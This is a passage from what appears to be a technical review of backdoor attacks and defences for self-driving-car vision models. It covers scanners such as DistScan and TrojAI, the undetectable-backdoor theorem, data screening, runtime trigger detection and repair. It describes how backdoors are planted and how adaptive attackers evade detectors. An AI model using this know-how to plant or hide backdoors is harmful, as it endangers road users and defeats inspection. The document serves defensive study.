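A detector makes far more predictions than it reports. A step called non-maximum suppression (NMS) deletes weaker boxes that overlap stronger ones. *Detecting Backdoors in Object Detection via Pre-NMS Prediction Distribution Shift* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) introduced DistScan, which examines the predictions before this step. A clean detector's raw predictions roughly follow the class frequencies of its training data, so if 60% of the labelled objects were cars, about 60% of the raw predictions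 should be cars. Wang, Zhao and colleagues found that a backdoor shifts these shares, even on images without the trigger.

The buyer runs the detector on a few hundred clean images, discards predictions with a confidence below 0.0005, and counts the rest by class. DistScan then compares the shares $B_c$ of the predictions with the shares $R_c$ of the training labels, using the Jensen-Shannon divergence:

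$$D = \frac{1}{2} \sum_c B_c \ln \frac{B_c}{M_c} + \frac{1}{2} \sum_c R_c \ln \frac{R_c}{M_c}, \qquad M_c = \frac{B_c + R_c}{2}$$

D is zero when the shares are identical and grows as they differ more. Suppose the training labels were 60% cars, 30% pedestrians and 10% bicycles. A detector whose raw predictions split 58/31/11 has a D of about 0.0002, while one whose predictions split 75/18/7 has a D of about 0.013. If the cut-off is 0.005, DistScan flags only the second detector.

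The tests covered 288 YOLOv5 and Faster R-CNN detectors, 72 clean and 216 backdoored, and used two collections of everyday photographs. The backdoors affected the whole scene, by making all objects vanish, changing their classes or flooding the image with false boxes. DistScan's average accuracy across the 12 combinations of network, dataset and attack was 96.99%. Module inconsistency analysis works only on Faster R-CNN. For one of the attacks that change classes, it flagged 83% of the backdoored models but also 67% of the clean ones.

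ODSCAN flagged none of the models in these tests. The main reason, according to Wang, Zhao and colleagues, is that it looks for a patch that turns one particular class into another, which is not how the scene-wide attacks work. Their triggers also included patterns such as a chessboard, whereas ODSCAN assumes a solid colour. It scored 94% on TrojAI's models, where the triggers better matched its assumptions. A buyer doesn't know which kind of backdoor to expect, and passing one scanner is weak evidence against the kinds it wasn't built to find.

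DistScan's 96.99% is also a best case. For each method, Wang, Zhao and colleagues used the cut-off that gave the highest accuracy on the tested models. They must have chosen it separately for different attacks, because the same 18 clean YOLOv5 models produced a false alarm rate of 5.6% in the test with vanishing objects and 0% in the other two. A buyer has to choose one cut-off before knowing whether the model has a backdoor or what the backdoor does. The researchers also tested setting the cut-off from clean models alone, which is closer to the buyer's situation.

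DistScan's accuracy also depends on its other settings. For Faster R-CNN, it uses images cropped to a single object, and switching to full images cut its accuracy on one dataset from 96% to 68%. Raising the minimum confidence from 0.0005 to 0.001 had a similar effect on the other dataset. On 360 further models, which included new types of network and attacks on individual objects, DistScan's average AUC was 0.87, against 0.58 for ODSCAN and 0.73 for module inconsistency analysis. The 0.87 average is probably a better guide to how DistScan would do on an unfamiliar model.

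The buyer also needs the training set's class frequencies, and normally has to trust the seller for them. A shift in the predictions does not always point to an attack, because developers often show a network rare classes more frequently than they occur in the data, which could shift a clean detector's predictions in the same way. None of the test images came from driving datasets, where cars usually far outnumber other objects.

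### What the TrojAI contest found

TrojAI tested scanners on a much larger scale. Its engineers trained 19,264 models for the contest, including roughly 6,800 image classifiers and 918 object detectors. About half of all the models had backdoors. The early rounds used artificial traffic signs pasted onto street scenes, with a coloured polygon or a filter as the trigger. The engineers also tried to make all the models accurate and resistant to adversarial examples, so that a scanner couldn't score well just by spotting badly trained networks.

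Each team received labelled models to develop its scanner and then sent the software to NIST, which ran it on hidden models, on machines without internet access. Teams could submit about every 12 hours, which might have let them adapt gradually to the hidden models, so NIST kept a separate holdout set to check for this.

The table shows the best AUC that Reese and colleagues list for trigger inversion, and for weight analysis where there is a comparable figure.

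| Round | Models | Trigger inversion | Weight analysis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image classification, June 2020 | 1,200 | 0.91 | – |
| Image classification, August 2020 | 1,392 | 0.91 | – |
| Image classification, December 2020 | 1,584 | 0.92 | – |
| Image classification, February 2021 | 1,583 | 0.93 | – |
| Image classification, September 2022 | 720 | 0.86 | 0.99 |
| Object detection, August 2022 | 432 | 0.96 | 0.96 |
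| Object detection, February 2023 | 486 | 0.93 | 0.75 |

These are the best results from several competing teams, whose results varied widely. In February 2021, another team's trigger inversion reached only 0.61. Weight analysis did best in rounds with plenty of similar networks to learn from, while inversion did better when the networks varied.

A scanner with an AUC of 0.93 can catch far fewer than 93% of backdoors. If the suspicion scores of clean and poisoned models were normally distributed with the same spread, it would catch only about 40% of poisoned models at a false alarm rate of 1%. The contest initially scored scanners by cross-entropy, which penalises confident mistakes severely, so teams limited how confident their scores could be. The organisers later switched to AUC. A score of 0.9 from such a scanner therefore does not necessarily mean a 90% probability of a backdoor.

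NIST checked for overfitting by running scanners from the early rounds on all the sets of models. Many scanners did better on the models that the teams had trained with than on the hidden ones. One team made three submissions in a row that did very well on the training models and poorly on the hidden ones, before a later version closed much of the gap. Results on the hidden test set and the holdout set were similar, so the teams had apparently not tuned their scanners to the test set.

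Generalisation was a bigger problem. NIST took scanners from the second, third and fourth rounds and ran each on the models from the other two. All three rounds involved classifiers for artificial traffic signs, but a scanner that did well in its own round often did poorly in the others. One team's software worked well on the third round but badly on the second and fourth. Another team's scanners generalised better with each new round, which suggests that variety in the training models helps. The teams had to do substantial new work to move to a different kind of task, such as from images to text.

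Reese and colleagues also describe false alarms as a major issue throughout the programme. A small patch with a strong effect may be a planted trigger, an adversarial example or a sign of a class that the network handles badly, so teams had to add filters to remove the false alarms. In this respect the contest was easier than a carmaker's own inspection, because half the contest models had a backdoor.

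### How many alarms would be true?

Backdoors are probably much rarer among the models that companies actually buy. Let π be the share of models with a backdoor, d the share of those that the scanner flags, and f the share of clean models that it flags by mistake. The chance that a flagged model really has a backdoor is

$$P(\text{backdoor} \mid \text{alarm}) = \frac{\pi d}{\pi d + (1 - \pi) f}$$

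Across its 12 main tests, DistScan flagged an average of 94.4% of the poisoned detectors and 0.46% of the clean ones. Suppose companies scan 100,000 models and one in a thousand is poisoned. The scanner would flag about 94 of the 100 poisoned models and about 462 of the 99,900 clean ones, so only about 17% of its alarms would be true.

The false alarm rate affects this result far more than the detection rate does, and it is the less certain of the two. The 0.46% comes from a single false alarm in 216 results, because each of the 72 clean models was used in three tests. Counted once per model, the rate is one in 72, or 1.4%. The table shows how the result changes with the false alarm rate and the share of poisoned models, with detection fixed at 94.4%.

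| Poisoned models | False alarm rate | Alarms that are true |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.46% | 17% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1.4% | 6% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 5.6% | 2% |
| 1 in 10 | 0.46% | 96% |

If one model in a thousand were poisoned, a scanner's false alarm rate would have to be below about 0.1% for half its alarms to be true. Researchers would need to scan around 3,000 clean models without a false alarm to show a rate that low with 95% confidence. TrojAI's two rounds of object detectors together had fewer than 500 clean models.

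An alarm is still a reason to investigate. If a second scanner with the same error rates also flagged the model, the chance of a backdoor would rise from 17% to about 98%. That assumes the two scanners make independent mistakes, but two versions of trigger inversion might both react to the same natural vulnerability. The buyer can also look at other evidence, such as the seller's records or a candidate trigger that works on photographs. A buyer with reason to distrust the seller starts from a higher probability, as in the last row of the table.

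Passing the scan lowers a model's chance of having a backdoor from an assumed 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in 18,000, but only for the kinds of backdoor in DistScan's tests. The final figure is low mostly because backdoors were assumed to be rare in the first place.

### Backdoors that inspection cannot find

Better scanners could reduce these errors, but there is a theoretical limit. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022), Shafi Goldwasser and colleagues proved that some backdoors are out of reach of any efficient inspection. They call a backdoor undetectable if every efficient procedure D that outputs 1 for "backdoor" and 0 for "clean" satisfies

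$$\big|\Pr[D(\tilde{F}) = 1] - \Pr[D(F) = 1]\big| \leq \varepsilon(n)$$

Here F is an honestly trained model and $\tilde{F}$ is one with the backdoor. n measures the length of the attacker's secret key, and ε(n) shrinks faster than one divided by any fixed power of n. In the base-rate formula, d and f are practically equal. If a scanner flags 5% of clean models, it also flags about 5% of models with this kind of backdoor, so an alarm leaves the probability of a backdoor unchanged at one in a thousand.

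The theorem has two main versions, with different assumptions. One covers an inspector who can only give the model inputs and look at the outputs. If secure digital signatures exist, which is a standard assumption in cryptography, an attacker can add a backdoor to any classifier so that no efficient inspector can find even one input on which the original and the altered version disagree. Ordinary test accuracy therefore stays practically the same. An inspector who can read the weights could still detect this backdoor, because the network has to contain extra parts that check the signature.

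In the other version, the inspector sees all the weights and the training data. This version applies to random Fourier feature networks, which have one layer of random weights that training never changes and a second layer that learns from the data. The dishonest trainer tampers only with the random numbers and otherwise trains the model honestly. The proof assumes that no efficient algorithm can solve a problem called continuous learning with errors. Cryptographers have good reasons to believe this, since such an algorithm would also solve lattice problems that some modern encryption depends on.

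The theorem does not show that the backdoors described so far are undetectable. Physical triggers need no key, so a buyer might find one by searching or by chance. The backdoors in the theorem respond only to precise, key-dependent changes spread across the input values. Camera noise and changing distance would probably disturb these changes, although an attacker who could edit the image inside the car would not have this problem. Goldwasser and colleagues also did not prove the visible-weights version of the theorem for the deep networks that cars use.

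But the theorem does mean that no scanner can certify, with any realistic amount of computing power, that an arbitrary model from an untrusted seller has no backdoor. A clean scan is evidence against only particular kinds of backdoor, so researchers should report the kinds they tested along with the accuracy.

A buyer that needs more assurance has to control how the model is made. For the random-feature networks in the theorem, it could supply the random numbers and check that the trainer used them. It can also repair every purchased model as a precaution, without first deciding whether the model has a backdoor. Reese and colleagues cite work by Goldwasser and colleagues as evidence that such repair may be practical even where detection fails.

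## Screening data, catching triggered inputs and repairing models

A carmaker that trains its own networks can look for poisoned samples before training, rather than waiting to repair a finished model. This requires the whole training set, which a buyer of finished networks usually lacks. The carmaker can also check each image for a trigger while the car is driving.

### Screening the training data

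A label audit needs only the images, the labels and reviewers whom the carmaker trusts. The reviewers can rank the images by loss, as Turner and colleagues did, to decide where to start. In a detector's training set, they also have to look for boxes that an attacker has deleted, and they can use a second detector, trained on other data, to find likely gaps. Suppose the set has a million objects, an attacker has deleted the boxes of 300 cars, and the second detector finds 90% of cars. If it also reports 5,000 other boxes that match no label, the reviewers have 5,270 boxes to check, 270 of which the attacker deleted. At ten seconds each, that takes about two working days. A label audit doesn't catch a clean-label attack, because the labels are correct.

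Activation clustering and spectral signatures, two methods from 2018, look for poisoned images by examining a network's internal features. The defender trains a network on the suspect data, runs every training image through it and records the activations of a late layer as a list of numbers, the feature vector. Poisoned images can stand out because the network gives them the same label as clean images for a different reason. It labels an ordinary speed limit sign "speed limit" because of its shape and number, but it gives a stop sign with a yellow square that label because of the square, and the image's feature vector still contains traces of a stop sign.

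Activation clustering, by Bryant Chen and colleagues, splits the feature vectors of each class into two groups. In a poisoned class, one group is often small and clearly separate, whereas the groups in a clean class tend to overlap and be similar in size. The defender can then inspect the images in the small group.

Spectral signatures, by Brandon Tran, Jerry Li and Aleksander Mądry, give each image in a class a score:

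$$q_i = \big((h_i - \bar{h}) \cdot v\big)^2$$

Here $h_i$ is the image's feature vector, $\bar{h}$ is the class average, and $v$ is the direction in which the class's vectors vary most. The defender deletes the images with the highest scores and retrains the network. To decide how many to delete, the defender needs a rough upper limit on the number of poisoned images.

The method needs enough poisoned samples to determine v. Suppose a class has 1,000 images, the clean vectors have a variance of 1 in most directions, and the poisoned ones lie 6 units away in one direction. If 50 images are poisoned, the variance in that direction rises to about 2.7, so v points that way. A typical poisoned image then scores more than 30 and a typical clean one about 1. With only 5 poisoned images, the variance is about 1.2. If the difference between day and night produces a variance of 1.5 in some other direction,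 v will point in that direction instead, and the poisoned images will get ordinary scores.

Correct labels have a similar effect. A poisoned image in a clean-label attack really does show a speed limit sign, so its features differ from those of its class only because of the trigger. If the trigger puts it 2 units away instead of 6, even 50 such images raise the variance to only about 1.2.

In *Mirage*, their study of a clean-label attack on lidar detectors, Parsons and Li discuss these methods and expect them to fail. One reason is that a feature vector for a whole scene dilutes the trigger among many harmless objects. Clustering the vectors of individual objects would reduce this problem, but nobody has settled which statistic to use for a detector that outputs a varying number of boxes. Clustering also doesn't help if the attacker has deleted a box, because the object then has no entry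 in any class. They did not test any defence, so their conclusion is an informed prediction.

They also considered searching the scans for the trigger. Reflective sheeting would show up as a compact patch of very strong reflections, but so do the traffic signs throughout KITTI. A simpler filter for physically impossible point counts might have caught their overly dense digital trigger, but it would not detect a real object used as the trigger.

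### Testing each image for a trigger

STRIP, which Yansong Gao and colleagues published in 2019, works while the system is running. It blends the incoming image with many clean ones, classifies every mixture and measures how much the answers vary. The measure is the average entropy over N mixtures:

$$H = -\frac{1}{N} \sum_{n=1}^{N} \sum_{c} p_{n,c} \log_2 p_{n,c}$$

where $p_{n,c}$ is the probability that the network gives to class c for mixture n. If the network typically splits its probability 40/30/20/10 over four classes, H is about 1.8. If a trigger keeps one class at 97% whatever the other image shows, H is about 0.2, and STRIP raises an alarm.

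The defender needs only some clean images and the network's class probabilities, but the method assumes that the trigger survives the blending and works on any input. *Stealthy and Robust Backdoor Attack against 3D Point Clouds* (2024) describes the same assumption behind two checks for lidar-like data, one that overlays point clouds and one that damages them to varying degrees. A trigger that affects only stop signs breaks this assumption, because a stop sign blended with another sign may no longer count as a stop sign.

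*Test-Time Backdoor Detection for Object Detection Models* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) introduces TRACE, which needs an object detector's boxes and confidence scores and some public images, but not the detector's weights or training data.

To find false objects, TRACE faintly blends the camera image with 30 different backgrounds and measures how much the network's confidence in each object varies. Confidence in a real car depends partly on its surroundings, because cars are usually on roads. A trigger that the network reports as a person gets nearly the same confidence against every background, so an object with unusually steady confidence is suspicious.

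Stop signs complicate this test because they all have the same shape and colour, and detectors recognise them about as steadily as a trigger. TRACE therefore compares each steadily recognised object with a reference picture of its reported class and clears it if the two look alike. A stop sign that a backdoored network classifies as a speed limit sign would not match its reference picture, so TRACE should still treat it as suspicious.

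Vanished objects have no confidence score to measure, so TRACE pastes a small picture of a stop sign at many places in the image. In an ordinary image, the detector finds the pasted sign almost anywhere. Near a trigger that suppresses objects, its confidence in the sign drops sharply. When the pasted sign covers the trigger, the confidence recovers and hidden objects can reappear. TRACE combines the two tests into one score:

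$$T = \sigma(V_{\text{paste}}) - \sigma(V_{\text{background}}), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}$$

$V_{\text{paste}}$ measures how much the results vary with the position of the pasted sign, and $V_{\text{background}}$ is the variance of the steadiest suspicious object. A high T suggests a trigger.

TRACE's average AUC over seven attacks on a YOLO detector was 0.91 on images of synthetic traffic signs. Detector Cleanse, an earlier check for object detectors, reached 0.65, and STRIP reached 0.54, hardly better than guessing. On most other combinations of detector and dataset, TRACE's AUC was about 0.2 to 0.25 higher than Detector Cleanse's. The 30% improvement that Zhang and colleagues report is relative. TRACE did worst when the trigger was two ordinary objects appearing together, with an AUC between 0.75 and 0.85. Han and colleagues used this kind of trigger, traffic cones, against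 lane detectors rather than object detectors.

The researchers also tested attackers who know TRACE and control the training. One version of the backdoor that makes objects vanish still hid them 75% of the time, while TRACE's AUC fell to 0.58. This doesn't support the researchers' conclusion that the defence holds because backdoors that escape it lose much of their strength. A carmaker that buys a network from a dishonest supplier would face this kind of attacker.

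### Removing the trigger from the image

A car that detects a trigger still has to decide what the sign says. Doan, Abbasnejad and Ranasinghe (2019), in *Februus*, therefore clean the image instead of rejecting it. Their system first computes a heat map of the regions that most influenced the answer:

$$M = \max\Big(0, \; \sum_i \alpha_i \, a_i\Big)$$

Each $a_i$ is the activation map of one filter in the last convolutional layer, and $\alpha_i$ is the average effect of that map on the winning class's score. Februus greys out the regions above a cut-off, and a second network fills them in to resemble an ordinary image. The suspect classifier then labels the result. The defender needs the classifier's weights, unlabelled clean images to train the second network, and a small labelled set to choose the cut-off.

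Februus cut the attack success rate from 100% to 0% on German traffic signs with a digital Post-it note as the trigger. On Belgian signs with a flower, the rate fell to 0.12%. Accuracy on ordinary German signs fell from 96.8% to 95.1%, which is about 50% more errors, although Doan and colleagues report no loss of performance. The increase on Belgian signs was similar. One likely cause is that Februus removes the most influential part of a clean speed limit sign, the number, which the second network may then fill in incorrectly.

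The method has to guess more of the image when the trigger is larger. When the note covered a quarter of the German sign image, the attack almost always failed, but accuracy fell to 80.6%. In a face recognition test where the trigger worked only on certain people, the attack still succeeded 15% of the time. The method also assumes that the trigger is a separate region of the image, so it has nothing to cut out when the trigger is the rotation of the sign, as in Wu and colleagues' attack.

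Zeng, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *ODPure*, extend the idea to object detectors. They make 45 damaged versions of each image, using 15 kinds of damage such as blur, noise and snow at three strengths. An image generator repairs each version, and the detector runs on all of them. ODPure then groups boxes of the same class whose distance is small:

$$D = (1 - \text{IoU}) + d$$

IoU is the intersection over union of two boxes, and d is the distance between their centres as a share of the image size. Two boxes of 100 by 100 pixels, one shifted 20 pixels sideways in a 1,000-pixel-wide image, have a D of about 0.35, below the limit of 0.5. ODPure keeps only groups of at least 10 boxes and reports the most confident box in each. The method relies on real objects surviving the damage and repair more consistently than the effects of a trigger.

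The researchers tested it on everyday photographs from COCO. The table shows attack success rates in percent. The original trigger was a chessboard pattern, and the last column shows results for a different trigger, a picture of a Poké Ball from a video game.

| Intended fault | Detector | Chessboard, no defence | Chessboard, ODPure | Poké Ball, ODPure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong class | YOLOv5 | 94.6 | 1.5 | 31.1 |
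| Wrong class | Faster R-CNN | 91.9 | 16.3 | 34.9 |
| Object vanishes | YOLOv5 | 99.9 | 25.4 | 26.2 |
| Object vanishes | Faster R-CNN | 81.7 | 28.0 | 21.3 |
| False object | YOLOv5 | 99.8 | 0.0 | 29.2 |
| False object | Faster R-CNN | 95.4 | 0.0 | 12.0 |

Accuracy stayed within about three points of the clean level, a good result for such heavy processing. But hidden objects stayed hidden about a quarter of the time, and missing a pedestrian or car is probably the most dangerous of these faults. In most cases, the trigger that looked like a real object also still worked more often than the chessboard, and an attacker would place real objects on a road.

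### Computing time and false alarms in a moving car

A camera that records ten images per second leaves 100 milliseconds to process each one. Doan and colleagues cite about the same figure as an acceptable delay for a self-driving car, but perception and planning have to fit into it too. On a desktop graphics card, their defense, Februus, added 6 to 8 milliseconds per image in the simpler tasks and 30 in face recognition. A delay of 6 to 8 milliseconds could be acceptable for a sign classifier, although five signs in view would take about 40 milliseconds if the car processed them one after another.

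The methods for detectors are much slower. With its recommended settings, TRACE runs the detector about 80 extra times per image. At 10 milliseconds per run, this adds 0.8 seconds, during which a car at 50 km/h travels 11 metres. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge the extra time as a limitation. ODPure runs an image generator 45 times, which would take 4.5 seconds even at a tenth of a second each. Parallel hardware would shorten both delays but use more power and cost more.

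False alarms are just as serious a problem. If TRACE's scores for clean and triggered images were normally distributed with the same spread, an AUC of 0.91 would mean that it catches about 35% of triggered images at a false alarm rate of 1%. At a rate of 0.1%, it would catch about 12%, and the car would still have a false alarm every 100 seconds or so. Waiting for several alarms in a row is of limited help, because an odd but harmless object stays in view for many images and can set off an alarm in each.

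The car also needs a way to respond when a detector flags an image. If it ignores the image, it may miss a real stop sign. It can rely on its map, its lidar or earlier images instead, or slow down, but needless braking is dangerous too.

Slow checks are therefore more useful at the company than in the car. A fast filter could mark suspicious images for upload, and engineers could examine them overnight with TRACE or ODPure. Reese and colleagues similarly suggest using a lightweight filter to reject suspicious inputs, then correcting the model later. Overnight analysis may come too late for the first car that meets the trigger, but it could expose the backdoor before the rest of the fleet encounters the trigger.

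### Repairing a suspect network

Once engineers suspect a backdoor, the obvious repair is fine-tuning, or continued training on clean images. This can fail because clean images don't contain the trigger. In the toy classifier from the discussion of training, b, the weight on the yellow square, stays at −4 however long fine-tuning lasts. In a real network, the backdoor shares weights with ordinary features, so fine-tuning weakens it, but often slowly, as with the lane-detection backdoor BadLANE.

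Engineers who have recovered the trigger, for instance by trigger inversion, can do better by adding it to clean images, keeping the correct labels and training on those images. In the toy classifier, this training pushes b back towards 0. How well it works depends on how closely the recovered trigger matches the real one.

Pruning deletes neurons that are mostly inactive on clean images, so it would remove b from the toy classifier. It fails when the trigger and ordinary features share neurons, which is probably why fine-pruning did not help with Han and colleagues' lane detector.

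In distillation, one network learns to imitate another. A common version uses a fine-tuned copy of the suspect network as the teacher and trains the suspect network on clean images to respond to the same parts of each image as the teacher. Reese and colleagues cite a version that needs only 5% of the clean training data. The images have to be clean because a teacher that still has some of the backdoor would pass it on through triggered images.

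TrojAI's teams also developed methods that need little clean data. SEAM trains the network on clean images with random labels until it loses both its normal accuracy and the backdoor, then restores the accuracy with a small set of correctly labeled images. ETF-FT replaces the last layer with fixed, evenly spaced class directions and retrains the rest of the network, which removes any advantage the last layer gave the attacker's target class.

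To compare repairs, the programme used a measure called fidelity:

$$\text{Fidelity} = \frac{A_{\text{before}} - A_{\text{after}}}{A_{\text{before}}} \times \frac{C_{\text{after}}}{C_{\text{before}}}$$

A is the attack success rate and C the clean accuracy. For a network without a backdoor, only the second factor counts. Reese and colleagues give these results for street-sign classifiers:

| Method | Attack success after | Accuracy, networks with a backdoor | Accuracy, clean networks | Fidelity |
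|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple weight pruning | 24% | 71% | 51% | 0.52 |
| Rejecting suspicious inputs | 20% | 84% | 91% | 0.79 |
| Correcting the activations | 7% | 96% | 98% | 0.94 |

The paper also reports a fidelity of 0.97 for the best method, but 0.94 fits the other columns better. If the attacks almost always worked before the repair, the backdoored networks would score about 0.89 and the clean ones 0.98, for an average of about 0.94.

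Pruning cut the accuracy of clean networks to 51%. A carmaker that used such a crude method to repair every purchased network, without knowing which ones have a backdoor, would therefore greatly reduce the accuracy of the clean ones.

The best result came from a method that leaves the backdoor in the network. A second network, developed by SRI International, compares the activations for each new image with those for 300 reference images and corrects the new image's activations before the classifier answers. It has to run constantly in the car. The researchers trained it on 288 street-sign classifiers, half of them with backdoors, and some images containing the triggers. A carmaker would have to build a similar collection for its own networks. In a separate test with reference images from another domain, the attack success rate rose from 18% to 29%.

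Even a 7% success rate per image can be too high for a car that keeps detected signs in memory, because over ten independent images the trigger would succeed at least once on about half of all approaches.

Reese and colleagues conclude that removing a backdoor completely without damaging normal performance is an unsolved scientific problem. Repairs reduce the threat, but the defender cannot be certain that the model is clean. A carmaker that doesn't know the trigger also cannot calculate the fidelity of its own repair. If it has training data that it trusts, training a new network from scratch is safer.

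### Lanes and 3D boxes

Most of these methods assume that the network gives one class label per image, which is why STRIP does not work on lane detectors. Replacing STRIP's entropy measure with a measure of how much the lanes move would not be enough, because a blend of two road scenes has no correct lane layout to compare with. Februus needs the winning class's score to draw its heat map, and a vanished object has no such score. Reese and colleagues warn that methods based on such maps may not work for object detection and segmentation.

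A 3D detector has the same difficulties as a camera detector, and its data are also sparse. Defences against backdoors do exist for classifiers that name a single object from its point cloud. *Detecting Backdoor Attacks Against Point Cloud Classifiers* (Xiang, Miller and colleagues, 2021) uses a form of trigger inversion that needs neither the training data nor a clean classifier for comparison. *CloudFort* (2024) divides a point cloud into parts and combines the predictions for them. *Safety in Embodied AI* (Li, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), a survey of more than 500 papers on robots and vehicles, overlooks such defences when it states that nobody has proposed a dedicated defence against backdoors in spatial perception, which it defines to include these classifiers.

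The statement does appear to hold for lidar object detectors. *Mirage*, published a month after the survey, names no backdoor defence built for them, and Parsons and Li explain why existing defences don't transfer. CloudFort, for example, combines several predictions about one object, whereas a part of a driving scene can contain several objects or none. The survey alone would be weak evidence, because its list of backdoor defences for perception also omits ODSCAN and TRACE, which exist for camera detectors.

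A carmaker could still clean each lidar scan before the detector processes it. *Stealthy and Robust Backdoor Attack against 3D Point Clouds* describes random rotation as an effective way to disrupt triggers, and other methods delete points that look like outliers. But many of these methods were designed for single objects of a few thousand points, and a driving scan has about 100,000. Deleting points is also riskier for distant pedestrians, who return so few points that an outlier filter could hide them even when there is no attack.

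## What defences against adversarial inputs do and do not cover

Random rotation and outlier filters are also used against adversarial examples, and engineers have studied defences against those for longer than defences against backdoors. Engineers use an adversarial defence to help a model they already trust withstand any small change to its input, whereas they look for a backdoor to find out whether they can trust the model at all. A network that a supplier describes to a carmaker as robust may therefore still respond to a planted trigger.

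### Adversarial training

Ordinary training lowers the loss on each image as the camera recorded it. Adversarial training lowers the loss on the worst version of each image. With the symbols used above, the objective that Gao, Wu and colleagues (2022) give in *On the Effectiveness of Adversarial Training against Backdoor Attacks* is

$$\min_{\Theta} \; \sum_{i=1}^{S} \left[ \max_{x \in \mathcal{B}(x_i)} \mathcal{L}\left(F_\Theta(x), z_i\right) \right]$$

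The inner part searches the allowed set $\mathcal{B}(x_i)$ for the version of image i that the network gets most wrong, and the outer part adjusts the weights to get that version right. The usual search method, projected gradient descent (PGD), takes several small steps that raise the loss and pulls the image back into the allowed set after each one. With five steps per image, this takes about six times as much computing as standard training.

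In the toy classifier from the discussion of training, an attacker who shifted all 10,000 pixels by 3% could lower a stop sign's score from +2 to −1. Suppose 3,000 of those pixels carry nearly all the information. A classifier that uses only them still scores about +2, and the same attack lowers its score by just 0.9. Adversarial training pushes the weights toward such a classifier. It does not push b, the weight on the yellow square, up or down, because no 3% change to a clean image produces a yellow square.

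Adversarial training can substantially lower accuracy on clean inputs. Weng, Lee and Wu (2020), in *On the Trade-off between Adversarial and Backdoor Robustness*, trained classifiers with and without it. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, adversarial training raised accuracy on adversarial examples from 0% to 48.9% and lowered clean accuracy from 90% to 79.3%. On ImageNet, it raised accuracy on adversarial examples from 0.1% to 18.4% and lowered clean accuracy from 72.4% to 55.5%.

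*Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy* (Zhang, Xing and colleagues, 2019) splits the error on adversarial examples into two parts. Natural error is the share of images that the network gets wrong even when they are unaltered, and boundary error is the share that it gets right until someone changes them slightly. In the paper's CIFAR-10 result, the total error of 51.1% consists of 20.7% natural error and 30.4% boundary error. Its training method, TRADES, lets engineers choose how much of one to accept to reduce the other.

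Adversarial training also protects mainly against the kinds of attack used in training. *AdROD* (2026), which proposes a different defence for driving detectors, compared it with two adversarially trained detectors in a test on stop signs. Both of these detectors lost robustness when the attack differed from the one in training, and the detector trained on attacks against people did noticeably worse than the one trained on attacks against stop signs. *SABER* (2025) reports a similar problem for BEVDet, which turns camera images into a view from above. The researchers replaced 10% of its training data with PGD examples and fine-tuned it for two passes through the data. Its accuracy still fell substantially when they inserted a 3D adversarial object into the scenes, even though they had optimised the object against the original detector rather than the fine-tuned one. Two passes is little training,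 so a longer run might have helped more.

Changing the network's design has helped somewhat. According to *Multi-Task Consistency-based Detection of Adversarial Attacks* (2026), RobustDet, a detector that uses different weights for ordinary and adversarial images, beats two adversarial training methods on both kinds of image. However, its mAP is still at least 20 points lower on adversarial images than on ordinary ones.

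### Randomized smoothing

A network that withstands PGD may still fail against a more effective search for adversarial inputs. Randomized smoothing provides a proof of robustness instead. The system makes many copies of the image, adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to each, classifies them all and returns the most common answer.

Let $p_1$ be the probability that a noisy copy gets the winning label. If an attacker moves the image by a distance ρ, the noisy copies of the old and new images still overlap heavily, so the winner's probability cannot fall below $\Phi(\Phi^{-1}(p_1) - \rho/\sigma)$, where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The winner keeps its majority as long as this exceeds one half, which gives the certified radius

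$$\rho < \sigma \, \Phi^{-1}(p_1)$$

Suppose brightness runs from 0 to 1, σ is 0.25 and 90% of the noisy copies get the label "stop". The radius is then 0.25 × 1.28 = 0.32, measured as Euclidean distance over the whole image. A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 values, so an attacker who spreads the change evenly can shift each value by only about 0.006 within that radius, or 1.5 of the 255 brightness levels.

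A yellow note that covers 5 by 5 pixels and changes each of their 75 colour values by 0.5 moves the image a distance of 4.3, more than 13 times this radius. Taking more samples doesn't close the gap. Even if 100,000 noisy copies all got the same label, the radius at 99.9% confidence would be only 0.95. More noise would increase the radius but make the signs harder to read.

The distance between signs with different labels also limits the radius that any method can guarantee. Suppose a "30" differs from an "80" in 20 pixels that change from white to black, so the distance between the two signs is 7.7. No classifier can read both correctly and guarantee a radius above half of that, about 3.9, because the image halfway between them would need two different labels. A radius of 4.3 that covered every possible sticky note is therefore impossible for these signs. Larger triggers would require even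 larger radii. Two traffic cones that together change 1,200 pixels by 0.4 are at a distance of 24, and rotating a sign changes nearly the whole image.

### Certificates against patches

A sticker changes a few pixels by a large amount, so patch certificates assume a limit on the area changed instead of on how much each pixel changes. PatchCleanser, a 2022 method, covers parts of the image with masks chosen so that, wherever a patch of the assumed size lies, at least one mask hides it completely.

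Saxena, Verma and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Defense against Adversarial Patches on Traffic Signs via Mask-Aware Training*, applied this masking defence to German traffic signs. They assume the attacker can place one square patch covering 2.4% of the image. The defence uses 36 masks, which can be applied singly or in pairs in 666 ways, and it certifies an image if the classifier reads the clean sign correctly under all of them.

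Suppose a patched sign has the true label "stop" and mask A hides the patch. With A in place, the image is identical to the clean sign with A in place, so the answer is "stop" whatever second mask the system adds. The system first applies each mask alone. If all 36 answers agree, they are all "stop", because A's answer is among them. If they disagree, the system adds every second mask to each mask in the minority, and accepts a minority answer only if it never changes. It rejects a wrong minority answer because adding A changes that answer to "stop". If the majority is wrong, A is in the minority, and the system returns A's answer because no second mask changes it.

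The method certified only 4.8% of the signs with a normally trained ResNet-50. A mask big enough to hide a patch can also hide the digits, and without them a 30 looks like an 80. In a smaller network, the four central masks raised the error rate to 50–59%, and the method could not certify any of the 651 speed limit signs in the test. Saxena and colleagues then trained the networks on images covered by the same masks, especially the central ones, and the certified share for ResNet-50 rose to 60.0%.

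The reported loss of 2.4 points in clean accuracy is a comparison between two networks that both use the masks. An ordinary ResNet-50 without any defence classified 99.2% of clean signs correctly, while the certified system classified 93.7% correctly, making about eight times as many errors. Against adversarial patches, the system was right 85.7% of the time, compared with 76.6% for the ordinary network, but the patches were all digital and targeted the network, not the masking. If a 60 cm sign filled the image, the defence would cover a patch up to about 9 cm wide, enough for a sticky note but not for several stickers at once.

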